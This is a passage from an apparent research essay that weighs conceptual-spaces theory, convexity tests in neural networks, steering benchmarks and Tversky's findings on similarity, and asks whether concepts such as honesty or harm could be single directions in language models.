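Setting *p* to 2 gives Euclidean distance, and setting it to 1 gives city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment on dimensions that people perceive together, in which the best-fitting value of *p* was 1.7. At that value, the cells around prototypes are no longer exactly convex.

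City-block distance bends the boundaries further. If two prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (30, 10), the points (19, 0) and (9, 20) are both closer to the first prototype, but the point halfway between them, (14, 10), is closer to the second. So under this distance, even with only two prototypes, the region closer to one of them need not be a half-space.

His third point is that people may not treat all prototypes equally. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox might hesitate to call a new animal a fox. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples seen. That doubles the distance to the fox prototype and leaves the distance to the dog prototype almost unchanged. With the dog prototype at (0, 0) and the fox prototype at (3, 0), this person would call an animal a fox only if it fell inside a disc of radius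 2 centred on (4, 0). Everything outside the disc counts as a dog, so the dog region has a hole in it and is not convex.

Gärdenfors concedes much of the mathematics in his reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*. He agrees that prototype theory alone implies only star-shaped regions and that other distances can produce non-convex cells. But he had never offered convexity as a necessary truth. The published version, *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019), calls it an "empirically testable law for concepts". Convexity is a riskier prediction than star-shapedness, and Gärdenfors knows of no psychological data that support the weighted rule for dogs and foxes. He also doesn't think convexity depends on prototypes. For example, there is no prototypical length, but "long" and "short" still pick out convex regions.

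This defence is reasonable, but it means that the prediction has to be tested separately in each domain, and two of Gärdenfors's answers make testing harder. Hernández-Conde argued that the colours of swans are not convex, since swans are black or white but not grey. Gärdenfors replies that colour does not determine whether something is a swan, and that people would accept a yellow one. Without an independent way to decide which domains determine a concept, a defender could dismiss any domain where convexity seems to fail in the same way. Gärdenfors also acknowledges that his prediction about the shape of apples is not directly testable until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain.

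Both problems are worse for moral concepts. Gärdenfors restricts his analysis of adjectives to basic words that children learn early and leaves more abstract ones for later, so the single-domain rule may not apply to "honest" and "harmful". Harm can involve bodily injury, financial loss, intention and consent, which are not dimensions of one domain in the way that hue and brightness are. When dimensions are separable, city-block distance usually fits people's judgements better than Euclidean distance, and the derivation of convex cells does not hold for city-block distance. The colour evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that harm or honesty is convex in human thought, and the theory does not specify what space they would occupy.

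### Why a single direction is the stronger claim

A flat boundary divides a space into two convex regions. Conversely, if a concept and its absence are both convex and together fill the space, a flat boundary separates them. A concept is therefore a half-space exactly when both it and its absence are convex (leaving aside points on the boundary). For most convex regions, as with the cups, the absence is not convex, so evidence that a concept is convex does not show that it has a single direction.

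"Hot" covers every temperature above some point and "not hot" covers the rest, so both are convex and one direction is enough to separate them. "Lukewarm" is also convex, but "not lukewarm" isn't, because mixing colder and hotter water can produce lukewarm water. A score that rises steadily with temperature therefore can't pick out lukewarm water with a single cut-off. Conceptual spaces theory is compatible with a single direction for some concepts, and whether honesty is one of them depends largely on whether it is more like "hot" or "lukewarm".

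Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) note in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that a closed convex region is always an overlap of half-spaces. If a concept is convex, a monitor can therefore approximate it with several linear probes that must all agree, just as one limit on width and one on height identify the cups. A single probe can also catch every case, but it will also raise false alarms.

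A single linear probe works less well if the harmless requests form the convex region and harmful requests surround it. Each probe then catches only the harm on its side of the region, so a developer would need several probes and would have to flag a request when any one of them fires. Combining convex concepts with "and" preserves convexity, but combining them with "or" may not, so the harmful region may not be convex if "harmful" covers many different kinds of harm.

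Both claims can be checked against a finite set of labelled activations using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region containing them, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The data are compatible with a convex concept if no negative example lies inside the hull of the positive examples. They are compatible with a single direction only if the hulls of the positive and negative examples do not overlap.

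In thousands of dimensions, both conditions are easy to satisfy by chance, just as a probe can separate randomly labeled examples. A useful test of convexity must therefore also examine points between the examples.

### Convexity in neural networks

Tětková and colleagues developed two such tests. For the first, they chose pairs of examples that a network assigned to the same class and took both examples' activations at a given layer. They placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between these activations and ran the rest of the network from each point. The convexity score is the share of these points that the network still assigned to the class.

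The second test allows for curved data. It links each example to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path along these links between two members of a class, and counts how many examples on the path belong to the same class. A banana-shaped region would do badly on the first test if the straight line between its tips passed through another class, but it could get a perfect score on the second if the path followed the curve.

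Tětková and colleagues applied both tests to five networks they had trained to classify photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, blood cells and the movements of people wearing wrist sensors. Both scores were high in all five networks, and they generally rose when the researchers fine-tuned a network on the classes being tested. In the movement network, the straight-line score rose from about 80% at the first layer to 100% at the last. On the second test, every network scored above the baseline for random labels, which is about one divided by the number of classes, or 5% for the 20 newsgroup topics.

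The last layer scores 100% whatever the network has learned. The final step of these networks computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the largest, so each class is an overlap of half-spaces, which is always convex. The scores in earlier layers are more informative because later layers could have bent the boundaries into almost any shape.

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity helps learning, as Gärdenfors's theory suggests. They measured the convexity of each class before fine-tuning and compared it with how many members of the class the network recognised afterwards. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), which announced the journal version, reports that the more convex the regions are, the better the model learns. The correlations in the 2023 preprint were modest, at 0.24 for the straight-line score and 0.22 for the other score, so convexity would account for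 only 5 or 6% of the variation between classes. It also may not be the cause, since classes that are easy to tell apart could be both more convex and easier to learn.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found another correlation in image models, between convexity and how closely the models' representations agree with human behaviour.

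This is fairly good evidence that trained networks tend to form roughly convex categories, including categories of text. It doesn't show whether those categories are regions or directions, because neither test checks whether the space outside a class is also convex. And newsgroup topics differ in vocabulary far more than honest and dishonest answers do.

### Categories as polytopes

The proof about word pairs in the previous section applies only to concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female. "Is an animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore extended the account to give each category its own vector, with a length as well as a direction.

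They proved that, with a suitable choice of origin, a perfect vector for "animal" would have the same inner product with every animal word and an inner product of zero with every other word. If "dog" had a larger inner product than "cat", then pushing an activation towards "animal" would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", so the vector would represent more than animals in general. On this idealised account, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, whereas conceptual spaces place the robin nearer the centre of the bird region.

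A concept with several values then forms a polytope with one corner for each value. "Mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" would be the corners of a tetrahedron. In the theory, different levels of a hierarchy are also at right angles, so moving from "bird" to "mammal" leaves the strength of "animal" unchanged. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and reported that the geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3 matched that hierarchy.

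Random categories can produce much the same picture, however. Any four points that do not share a plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the averages of four random word lists would form one too. Right angles between levels can also arise without any meaning. Take four unrelated words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as random vectors in a large space nearly are. Call all four "animals", the first two "mammals" and the last two "birds", and represent each category by the average of its words:

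- "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- "mammal" is (½, ½, 0, 0)
- "bird" is (0, 0, ½, ½)

The difference between "mammal" and "bird" is (½, ½, −½, −½), and its inner product with "animal" is zero. Four unrelated words, such as "teapot", "seven", "gravel" and "opera", would produce the same seemingly perfect hierarchy. The vectors of Park and colleagues are not simple averages, but the example shows that a tetrahedron and some right angles are weak evidence on their own. A real "mammal" vector should also have a large inner product with the vector for a mammal that was not used to estimate it, whereas a random grouping gives no basis for predicting anything about new words.

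### Circles and local regions

A concept can have convex parts and still need more than one direction. For example, language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. If seven prototypes are evenly spaced around a circle, assigning each point to its nearest prototype divides the plane into seven convex wedges of about 51 degrees each. The region outside any one wedge, which spans about 309 degrees, is not convex.

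As long as the activations stay close to the circle, a straight line can separate any single day, or any run of consecutive days such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a line divides a circle into only two arcs. Moving in a straight line from one day to another takes the activation off the circle and through the middle, where no day is clearly represented. The same would be true of the months if a model arranged them in a circle.

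A more general alternative, proposed by Shafran and colleagues in 2026, models activations as a collection of local clouds, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. A cloud's directions describe differences among nearby activations and need not mean anything elsewhere in the space. To represent "animals", a researcher finds the cloud that best matches text about animals and uses its centre and directions together. These resemble a prototype with a region around it.

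### Comparing shapes by steering

If the shape of a concept matters, steering with the right shape should work better than steering with the wrong one. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models with one billion to 27 billion parameters.

Two of the methods find a single direction. Five find an affine subspace, which is a flat surface such as a line or a plane that need not pass through the origin:

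{*Lq* + *b*}

The offset *b* gives the surface's position, and the columns of *L* are the directions in which it extends. The researchers set *b* to the average activation for examples of the concept. The remaining methods were a set of directions from a sparse autoencoder, the local clouds of Shafran and colleagues, and a smooth curve through the averages for each value. The curve works only for ordered concepts such as days.

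They drew random points *s* from each shape and blended them into the activation *h* while the model answered an unrelated request:

*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α*s*

A second language model rated the answer on three qualities: whether it mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the request. A fourth rating measured variety, so a method that made the model mention only dogs would lose points on "animals". The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

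| Method | All concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine subspace (differences between class means) | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Local cloud | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Curve through all seven days | not tested | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

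Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions, mostly because they are offset from the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the same subspaces to the origin, the scores fell in all four models. The number of dimensions mattered much less. Affine methods scored about as well with one dimension as with 16, apart from slight gains for some concepts, so this result does not show that animals or countries need many directions.

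In Gemma-3-1B, the researchers also tried ignoring the estimated directions and scattering points evenly around the concept's average. This scored 1.39, well above the 1.04 for a single direction. They see this result as possible support for thinking of concepts as prototypes, but the same method did substantially worse in the other three models, so the directions contributed something there.

The comparison may also be unfair to single directions. The method draws random points symmetrically around the offset, which is zero for a single direction, so about half of the points would lie on the side opposite the concept. Ordinary steering always pushes towards the concept. The researchers also tried ordinary steering and found that it often made the model repeat a few examples of the concept. This repetition is a serious fault when the aim is to cover all animals, but it would matter less when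 the aim is to make a model more honest.

The curve had the highest score for days in Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, but it scored below a flat subspace in Llama-3.1-8B and about the same as the best flat subspace in Qwen-3.5-4B. No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt. Prompting did poorly in the smallest model but generally scored highest in the larger ones, except for days in Gemma-3-27B.

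None of the six concepts is a safety concept, and all of them have many values, so a single direction was unlikely to fit them. Appapogu and colleagues accept that one direction is often enough to steer a yes-or-no concept such as refusing a request. The benchmark is therefore relevant to honesty or harm only to the extent that each includes different kinds of things, as the concept of an animal does.

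## The case that similarity is not a distance

The vector and region accounts both assume that things are more alike the closer they lie in a space. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that people's judgements of similarity break the three rules any distance must obey, though he thought the evidence was stronger for some rules than for others. He called minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling". He proposed that people compare lists of features instead of measuring distances.

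### Minimality

If similarity depends only on distance, everything must be equally similar to itself, because everything is at distance zero from itself. Tversky's evidence against this comes from recognition experiments. People call some pairs of identical signals "same" more often than others, and in some experiments they identify an item as a particular other item more often than as itself.

These rates may not measure similarity, however. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, flashed letters on a screen and asked people to press the key for the letter they had seen. One group chose among C, H, E, O, F and P, and recognised O 83% of the time but C only 33% of the time. For a second group, Q and U replaced F and P, and recognition of O fell to 40%. This was probably because people who had glimpsed something round now had more plausible answers to choose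 from, not because O had become less similar to itself. Minimality fails only if recognition rates measure self-similarity, so Tversky's cautious verdict seems right.

### Symmetry

People say that a portrait resembles a person, not that the person resembles the portrait. Eleanor Rosch found that they also prefer "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". Tversky argued that people talk this way because similarity itself is asymmetric, and the less prominent thing is more similar to the prominent one than the prominent one is to it.

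He and Itamar Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries. In each pair, Israeli students considered one country more prominent. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two further groups of 77 then rated the similarity of the same pairs from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. The ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first (*t*(20) = 2.92, which would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries).

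The gap in the ratings was much smaller than the gap in the preferred phrases. Tversky and Gati put it at 0.42 points on the 20-point scale in *Studies of Similarity* (1978). In one of the larger differences, North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2 and China's similarity to North Korea about 13.1.

Another experiment measured confusions instead of opinions. On each trial, 32 people saw two block letters for about a thousandth of a second each and said whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. Tversky looked at pairs in which one letter contains the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard was the fuller letter and 12.4% when it was the simpler one. A preference for certain answers could explain such asymmetries in ordinary letter-naming tasks, but not here, because people could only answer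 "same" or "different".

Tversky also reanalyzed an older experiment in which 598 people compared Morse code signals. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different length, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first, and in 181 they did so more often when the longer signal came first. This confirms that order matters, but not that people judge a less prominent item to be more similar to a more prominent one than the reverse. Neither signal was a standard, so Tversky had to infer from the result which one people were comparing with the other.

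### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of objects *a* and *b*, then

S(*a*, *b*) = θf(*A* ∩ *B*) − αf(*A* − *B*) − βf(*B* − *A*)

The three terms cover the features the objects share, those only *a* has, and those only *b* has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task.

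The model produces asymmetry when combined with what Tversky called the focusing hypothesis. In the question "how similar is *a* to *b*?", people focus on *a*, so its distinctive features count for more (α > β). Suppose that the features North Korea and China share have a salience of 5, that those only North Korea has come to 2, and that those only China has come to 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

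- North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8
- China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

The asymmetry disappears if the two countries are equally salient. It also disappears if the question has no direction, as in "how similar are these countries to each other?", because there is then no reason for α and β to differ.

Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. One is that similarity rises when two objects gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one. Another is that if we hold one of the three terms fixed and vary the other two, the ranking does not depend on the fixed term's level. An experimenter can test these assumptions only if they know the features. A researcher free to choose the features and weights after seeing the data could fit a great many results.

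In one study, Tversky avoided this problem by asking different people for the features and the ratings. Forty people listed the features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. The number of shared and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72, which rose to 0.87 when he took into account how many people had named each feature. This is good evidence that features predict similarity, but the study did not include a spatial model, so it doesn't show that features predict similarity better than distances do.

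The adjustable weights also explain a result that no single distance could reproduce. Tversky and Gati asked 30 people which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 30 others which was more different. West and East Germany were chosen over Ceylon and Nepal both times, by 67% of the first group and 70% of the second. The two Germanys had many well-known features in common and many that set them apart. If people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, they can choose the same pair for both questions. Across 20 such comparisons, the two percentages for the better-known pair added up to 113.5 on average, but they would add up to 100 if both judgments relied on a single distance. The effect is modest, though, and ratings of similarity and difference for another set of country pairs had a correlation of −0.98.

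### The triangle inequality

Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The direct distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems longer than the route through Cuba, which the triangle inequality rules out.

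Ratings alone cannot show that dissimilarity violates the triangle inequality, as Corter explains. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, Cuba and Russia as 3, and Jamaica and Russia as 9. The inequality fails because 2 + 3 is less than 9. But a rating scale has no true zero, so someone who thinks similarity is a distance may add 4 to every rating. The inequality then holds, because 6 + 7 equals 13. A large enough constant always makes it hold, because the constant is added to both ratings in the sum but only once to the rating they are compared with.

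*Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (Tversky and Gati, 1982) closed this loophole by adding a second rule, segmental additivity, which requires distances along one dimension to add up. If three parallelograms differ only in size, the distance from the smallest to the largest must equal the sum of the two steps between them. Only one constant added to the distances can satisfy that equation, which fixes the zero point of the scale.

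Suppose two drawings differ by 3 units in size and 3 units in tilt. A third drawing with the size of one and the tilt of the other lies 3 units from each, so the triangle inequality allows the first two to be at most 6 apart. City-block distance gives exactly 6, and Euclidean distance gives about 4.2. Tversky and Gati found that people's responses implied a greater distance than either rule allows. They found this with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, using ratings, classification, inference and recognition errors. The size of the effect depended on how separable the dimensions were and how easily people could tell apart the levels within each one.

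At least one of the two rules must therefore fail for dimensions that people perceive separately. Euclidean and city-block distance both satisfy the two rules, so neither can be correct for items that vary on such dimensions. Some other distances remain possible. The square root of Euclidean distance, for example, obeys all three metric axioms but not segmental additivity.

Most psychologists collect ratings of similarity, not dissimilarity, and for decades nobody had worked out what the triangle inequality implied for them. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used a law proposed by Roger Shepard, under which similarity falls exponentially with distance (S = e^(−d)). The exponential turns the sum of two distances into a product of two similarities:

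S(*A*, *C*) ≥ S(*A*, *B*) × S(*B*, *C*)

Shepard's law states that similarity falls exponentially with distance. Under this law, if Jamaica's similarity to Cuba is 0.8 and Cuba's to Russia is 0.7, Jamaica's similarity to Russia must be at least the product of the two, 0.56. Yearsley and colleagues had 431 people rate triplets such as razor, knife and fork, and concluded that people can violate this limit. If similarity instead falls exponentially with the square of distance, the limit is lower and some violations may vanish. Yearsley and colleagues also assumed that the lowest rating means no similarity when they converted ratings from 1 to 9 into similarities from 0 to 1.

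Yearsley and colleagues explain the violations with a model that still uses vectors. In a simplified version, Jamaica and Russia are directions at right angles and Cuba lies halfway between them. If similarity is the square of the cosine, Cuba's similarity to each of the others is 0.5, while the similarity between Jamaica and Russia is 0, which is below the limit of 0.25. Concepts can therefore be directions in a space even when their similarities break the triangle inequality.

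### How context changes which features count

In the contrast model, the salience of a feature depends partly on what else people are considering. All the animals in a zoo are real, so being real does not help to tell them apart, but it does help once the set includes centaurs and mermaids. Tversky's diagnosticity principle states that a feature gains weight when it helps to sort the items into groups, and the items that share it then seem more alike.

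His best-known test asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The two lists differed in only one country:

| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

People tend to group the countries by politics when Poland is on the list, which puts Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, they tend to group them by geography, which puts Austria with Hungary. Changing that one country reversed whether people judged Sweden or Hungary more similar to Austria.

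Vote-splitting could explain much of this reversal, though. Corter notes that adding an option to a list takes more choices from similar options than from dissimilar ones. Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, just as Poland took them from Hungary. Sweden's share fell by 35 points, but the combined Scandinavian share fell by only 9, from 49% to 40%. Over 20 such pairs of lists, the average effect for a single country was 9 points, without correcting for vote-splitting.

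Ratings avoid this problem because raising one pair's score does not lower another's. Tversky and Gati asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries in lists that were all European, all American or half of each. Being European distinguishes countries in a mixed list but not in an all-European one, so neighbours should seem more alike in the mixed lists. Ratings in the mixed lists were 0.57 points higher on the 20-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, but it appeared in seven of the eight American pairs and only four of the eight European ones. Context probably does change similarity, but by much less than the Austrian example suggests.

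### Similarity between relations

Analogies compare relations instead of things. "Kitten is to cat as chick is to chicken" works because each pair is a young animal and its adult form. In the simplest spatial account, a relation is the displacement from one word to another, such as from "king" to "queen", and two relations are as similar as their displacements.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested whether people's judgements of how similar two relations are depend on the order of comparison. About a thousand people saw one word pair, thought about how its words were related, and then rated how similar the relation in a second pair was. Each of the 500 comparisons was shown in both orders, to different people. The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25.

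Some of the differences were large. "Angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, and the reverse order averaged 2.36. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. Angry people do not want to smile and exhausted people do not want to run, so the pairs seem similar in that order. But someone who sees "exhausted : run" first may think that running causes exhaustion, a relation that does not fit the second pair because smiling does not cause anger.

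To test the triangle inequality, they wrote 12 sets of three word pairs, in which the second pair shares one relation with the first and a different relation with the third. For example, a nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a mother has a baby as a frog has a tadpole, but a nurse is not to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Participants gave the two good analogies average scores of 5.44 and 5.43 out of 7, and the poor one 2.99.

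Whether these averages break the triangle inequality again depends on the zero point. If a perfect score of 7 means distance zero, they break it, because the two short distances add up to 3.13 and the long one is 4.01. Adding 0.9 to each distance removes the violation. The averages also break the multiplicative rule of Yearsley and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the good analogies score about 0.74 each, so the poor one should score at least 0.55, but it scores 0.33. The middle pair also changes its meaning depending on the pair beside it, which a fixed point cannot represent.

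Chen and colleagues ran the same triads through word2vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word one fixed vector. Neither system's scores differed significantly between the good and the poor analogies. With only 12 triads, that null result is weak evidence by itself. But the cosine is symmetric and obeys a version of the triangle inequality, so even better word vectors could not reproduce the asymmetries if they were compared with a fixed formula of this kind.

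### Keeping the distance and adding something to it

Several psychologists tried to explain Tversky's findings without giving up distances. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that things seem less alike when they lie in a crowded part of the space, perhaps because people make finer distinctions there. Her distance-density model adds a term for the crowding, D, around each item:

d′(*x*, *y*) = d(*x*, *y*) + αD(*x*) + βD(*y*)

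An item in a crowded region is then less similar to itself than an isolated one is, which accounts for failures of minimality. If people focus on the first item, so that α > β, the model also produces asymmetries. But it cannot violate the triangle inequality, because the crowding around *y* only adds to the total distance from *x* to *z* through *y*. Krumhansl therefore needed a further assumption, that people sometimes compare two things on only some of their dimensions, such as politics for Russia and Cuba. Yearsley and colleagues object that the model does not specify when people do this or which dimensions they use.

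The early evidence for the density model came from reanalyses of existing data, in which density was correlated with other properties. In one set of data on confusions between digits, its correlation with the number of shared features was 0.77. Corter, a former doctoral student of Tversky's, varied density directly in six experiments. In one, two groups of students rated the similarity of ellipses. Both groups saw the same nine ellipses, plus three near-copies of a target that differed between the groups. The density model predicts that the copies should make the target seem less similar to the other ellipses. Corter found a small difference in the opposite direction, which was not significant.

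Density had no detectable effect in the two other rating experiments or in two experiments on telling letters apart. It did affect the letter-naming task described earlier, but only through the answers available, because people answered "E" less often when F and P were on the list. These results are good evidence that density is not a general cause of asymmetry in similarity. However, the six experiments used only simple shapes and letters, so density could still cause asymmetry for richer items such as countries.

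Robert Nosofsky's stimulus-bias account is harder to dismiss. Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, summarise it as a symmetric similarity plus a separate bias for each item, which might come from how common or typical the item is, or how regular its shape is. For example, "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than the reverse, but this may be only because "tiger" is the more common word.

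A little algebra shows how close this account is to Tversky's. In the contrast model, the difference between the two directions is

S(*a*, *b*) − S(*b*, *a*) = (α − β)[f(*B* − *A*) − f(*A* − *B*)]

If the salience of separate features adds up, as Tversky often assumed, the shared features cancel and the right-hand side becomes (α − β)[f(*B*) − f(*A*)]. The asymmetry depends only on how salient each item is by itself. Adding a suitable bias for each item to a distance would produce the same asymmetries, so the asymmetries alone cannot show that similarity is not a distance.

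Bowdle and Gentner offer a third explanation, that the asymmetry comes from the act of comparing. People expect a comparison to tell them something new about its subject, so they put the more informative item second. In one experiment, students read pairs of similar stories. In one story, a monk spills his dinner and then fasts because he considers wasting food a sin, while another version leaves out the reason. Students clearly preferred to compare the less coherent story to the more coherent one. On this view, the 66 students who preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" were following a rule of conversation, and their choice is poor evidence about similarity itself.

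### How robust the asymmetries are

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to extend Tversky's findings and had trouble repeating them. All their ratings ran from 1 to 9, and Tversky's theory predicts higher numbers in the first column:

| Items | Less prominent item compared to more prominent | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Countries | 5.48 | 5.39 |
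| Animals, mixed with other items | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| Countries, mixed with other items | 5.48 | 5.52 |
| 30 varied pairs | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| 30 varied pairs, with people listing features | 5.06 | 5.08 |
| 12 selected pairs, same people rating both orders | 4.22 | 3.97 |

Only the last difference was significant. In that experiment, people rated each pair in one order and then immediately in the other. This makes a small effect easier to detect, but it may also have led people to think the two answers should differ. Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment that had found asymmetries between familiar and unfamiliar countries. They used the same materials and procedure and found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, which was not significant.

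The failures can't be explained simply by participants ignoring the order of the items. When people listed the features they had in mind, they named more distinctive features for the first item than for the second, as the focusing hypothesis predicts, but their ratings did not show the predicted asymmetry. However, different measures of prominence barely agreed with one another in these experiments, whereas Tversky's had agreed almost perfectly. The experimenters may therefore sometimes have predicted the asymmetry in the wrong direction, which would hide it in the averages. Even Tversky's own result held for only 15 of his 21 pairs.

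It is therefore too strong to call symmetry "apparently false" for ordinary ratings. Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts, and he and Gati conceded that their effects were "relatively small". They compared a spatial map of similarity to a surveyor's use of flat geometry, which works well over short distances although the earth is round. Letter confusions and comparisons between relations are better evidence of asymmetry than the country ratings. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index of how consistent a set of judgements is with symmetry, so researchers need not assume an answer in advance.

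### Where distance works and where it fails

Distances work best for simple perceptual qualities that people take in as a whole. Tversky accepted that a few dimensions may be enough for colours and tones, while faces, countries and personalities seem to need many separate features. Hyman and Well's *Perceptual separability and spatial models* found that Euclidean distance fits judgements of single patches of colour. City-block distance seemed to fit better when the two dimensions of colour were shown on separate parts of a card, so that people could easily tell them apart. According to Johannesson's *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions*, the same pattern usually holds for other dimensions.

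Even judgments of colour similarity are not perfectly symmetric. Rosch fixed one colour at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at the distance that felt right. They placed an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they placed the pure red to a fixed off-red. She found the same pattern with the angles of lines and with numbers, so distance only approximates similarity in these cases too, though often well.

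Distance approximates similarity less well when people can consider dimensions one at a time or when shared features matter. In the first case, Tversky and Gati found dissimilarities too large for the usual distances. In the second, Gati and Tversky's *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* studied the judgements of 244 students and found that giving two figures the same extra attribute made them seem more similar. Adding a shared attribute should not change Euclidean or city-block distance, because both count only differences.

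A fixed distance can still summarize average similarity ratings of countries fairly well, as long as the question and the list of countries stay the same. It is least suitable for relations, because "mother : baby" can mean caring for someone in one comparison and having offspring in the next.

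## Whether human similarity findings carry over to models

Evidence that human similarity breaks the rules of distance mostly does not count against finding honesty or harm along a direction in a language model. Language models represent everything as vectors, and Tversky's contrast model, which describes similarity without distances, reduces to vector arithmetic in which every feature has its own direction. Other findings about human concepts count more strongly against a single direction.

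### How vectors can produce asymmetry

Describe each object by a list of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every feature the object has. Assume that salience is additive, so that a set of features is as salient as the sum of its members. The features that only *a* has then amount to f(*A*) − f(*A* ∩ *B*), and those that only *b* has amount to f(*B*) − f(*A* ∩ *B*). Substituting these into the contrast model gives

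S(*a*, *b*) = (θ + α + β)f(*A* ∩ *B*) − αf(*A*) − βf(*B*)

The first term is an inner product. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives a 1 wherever both objects have a feature, and the sum of these products, weighted by salience, is f(*A* ∩ *B*). Each of the other two terms depends on only one object.

Suppose there are nine equally salient features. Object *a* has four of them, *b* has eight, and they share three:

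- *a* = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- *b* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

- S(*a*, *b*) = 1.7 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.5
- S(*b*, *a*) = 1.7 × 3 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.3

The difference of 1.2 equals (α − β)(f(*B*) − f(*A*)), or 0.3 × 4. The inner product is the same in both orders, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the terms for single objects. A linear probe can still detect any of the nine features perfectly, with a weight of 1 on that feature, 0 on the others, and a constant of −0.5.

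A probe can measure similarity to a fixed object *b*. To score how much another object resembles *b*, it adds 1.2 for each feature the object shares with *b*, subtracts 0.5 for each feature the object has that *b* lacks, and subtracts a constant of 1.6. To score how much *b* resembles the other object, it adds 1.5 for each shared feature, subtracts 0.2 for each feature *b* lacks, and subtracts a constant of 4. On this account, asymmetry means that the two scores correspond to different directions.

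The result depends on additivity. Tversky warned that a list of parts may not describe a shape adequately, because global properties such as symmetry also matter. Those properties can be features too, but only if the network has already computed them. Features can also represent a continuous dimension. In Tversky's example, a louder tone has all the features of a quieter one and more, so adding up the features gives the loudness.

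Nosofsky's stimulus-bias account has the same structure but does not tie it to features. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, tested a version that multiplies symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two items' prominence. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. A purely symmetric model left an average squared relative error of 0.154, and adding prominence reduced it to 0.043. This version has only eight more parameters per person, while each of the 36 pairs of countries could have had its own asymmetry. If the asymmetries had been random noise, eight extra parameters would have removed only about a fifth of the error, so most of the asymmetry probably came from individual countries rather than particular pairs. But six people is a very small sample, and Johannesson notes that some asymmetries can't be explained item by item. These may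 include the order effects for relations such as "angry : smile".

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia as two directions

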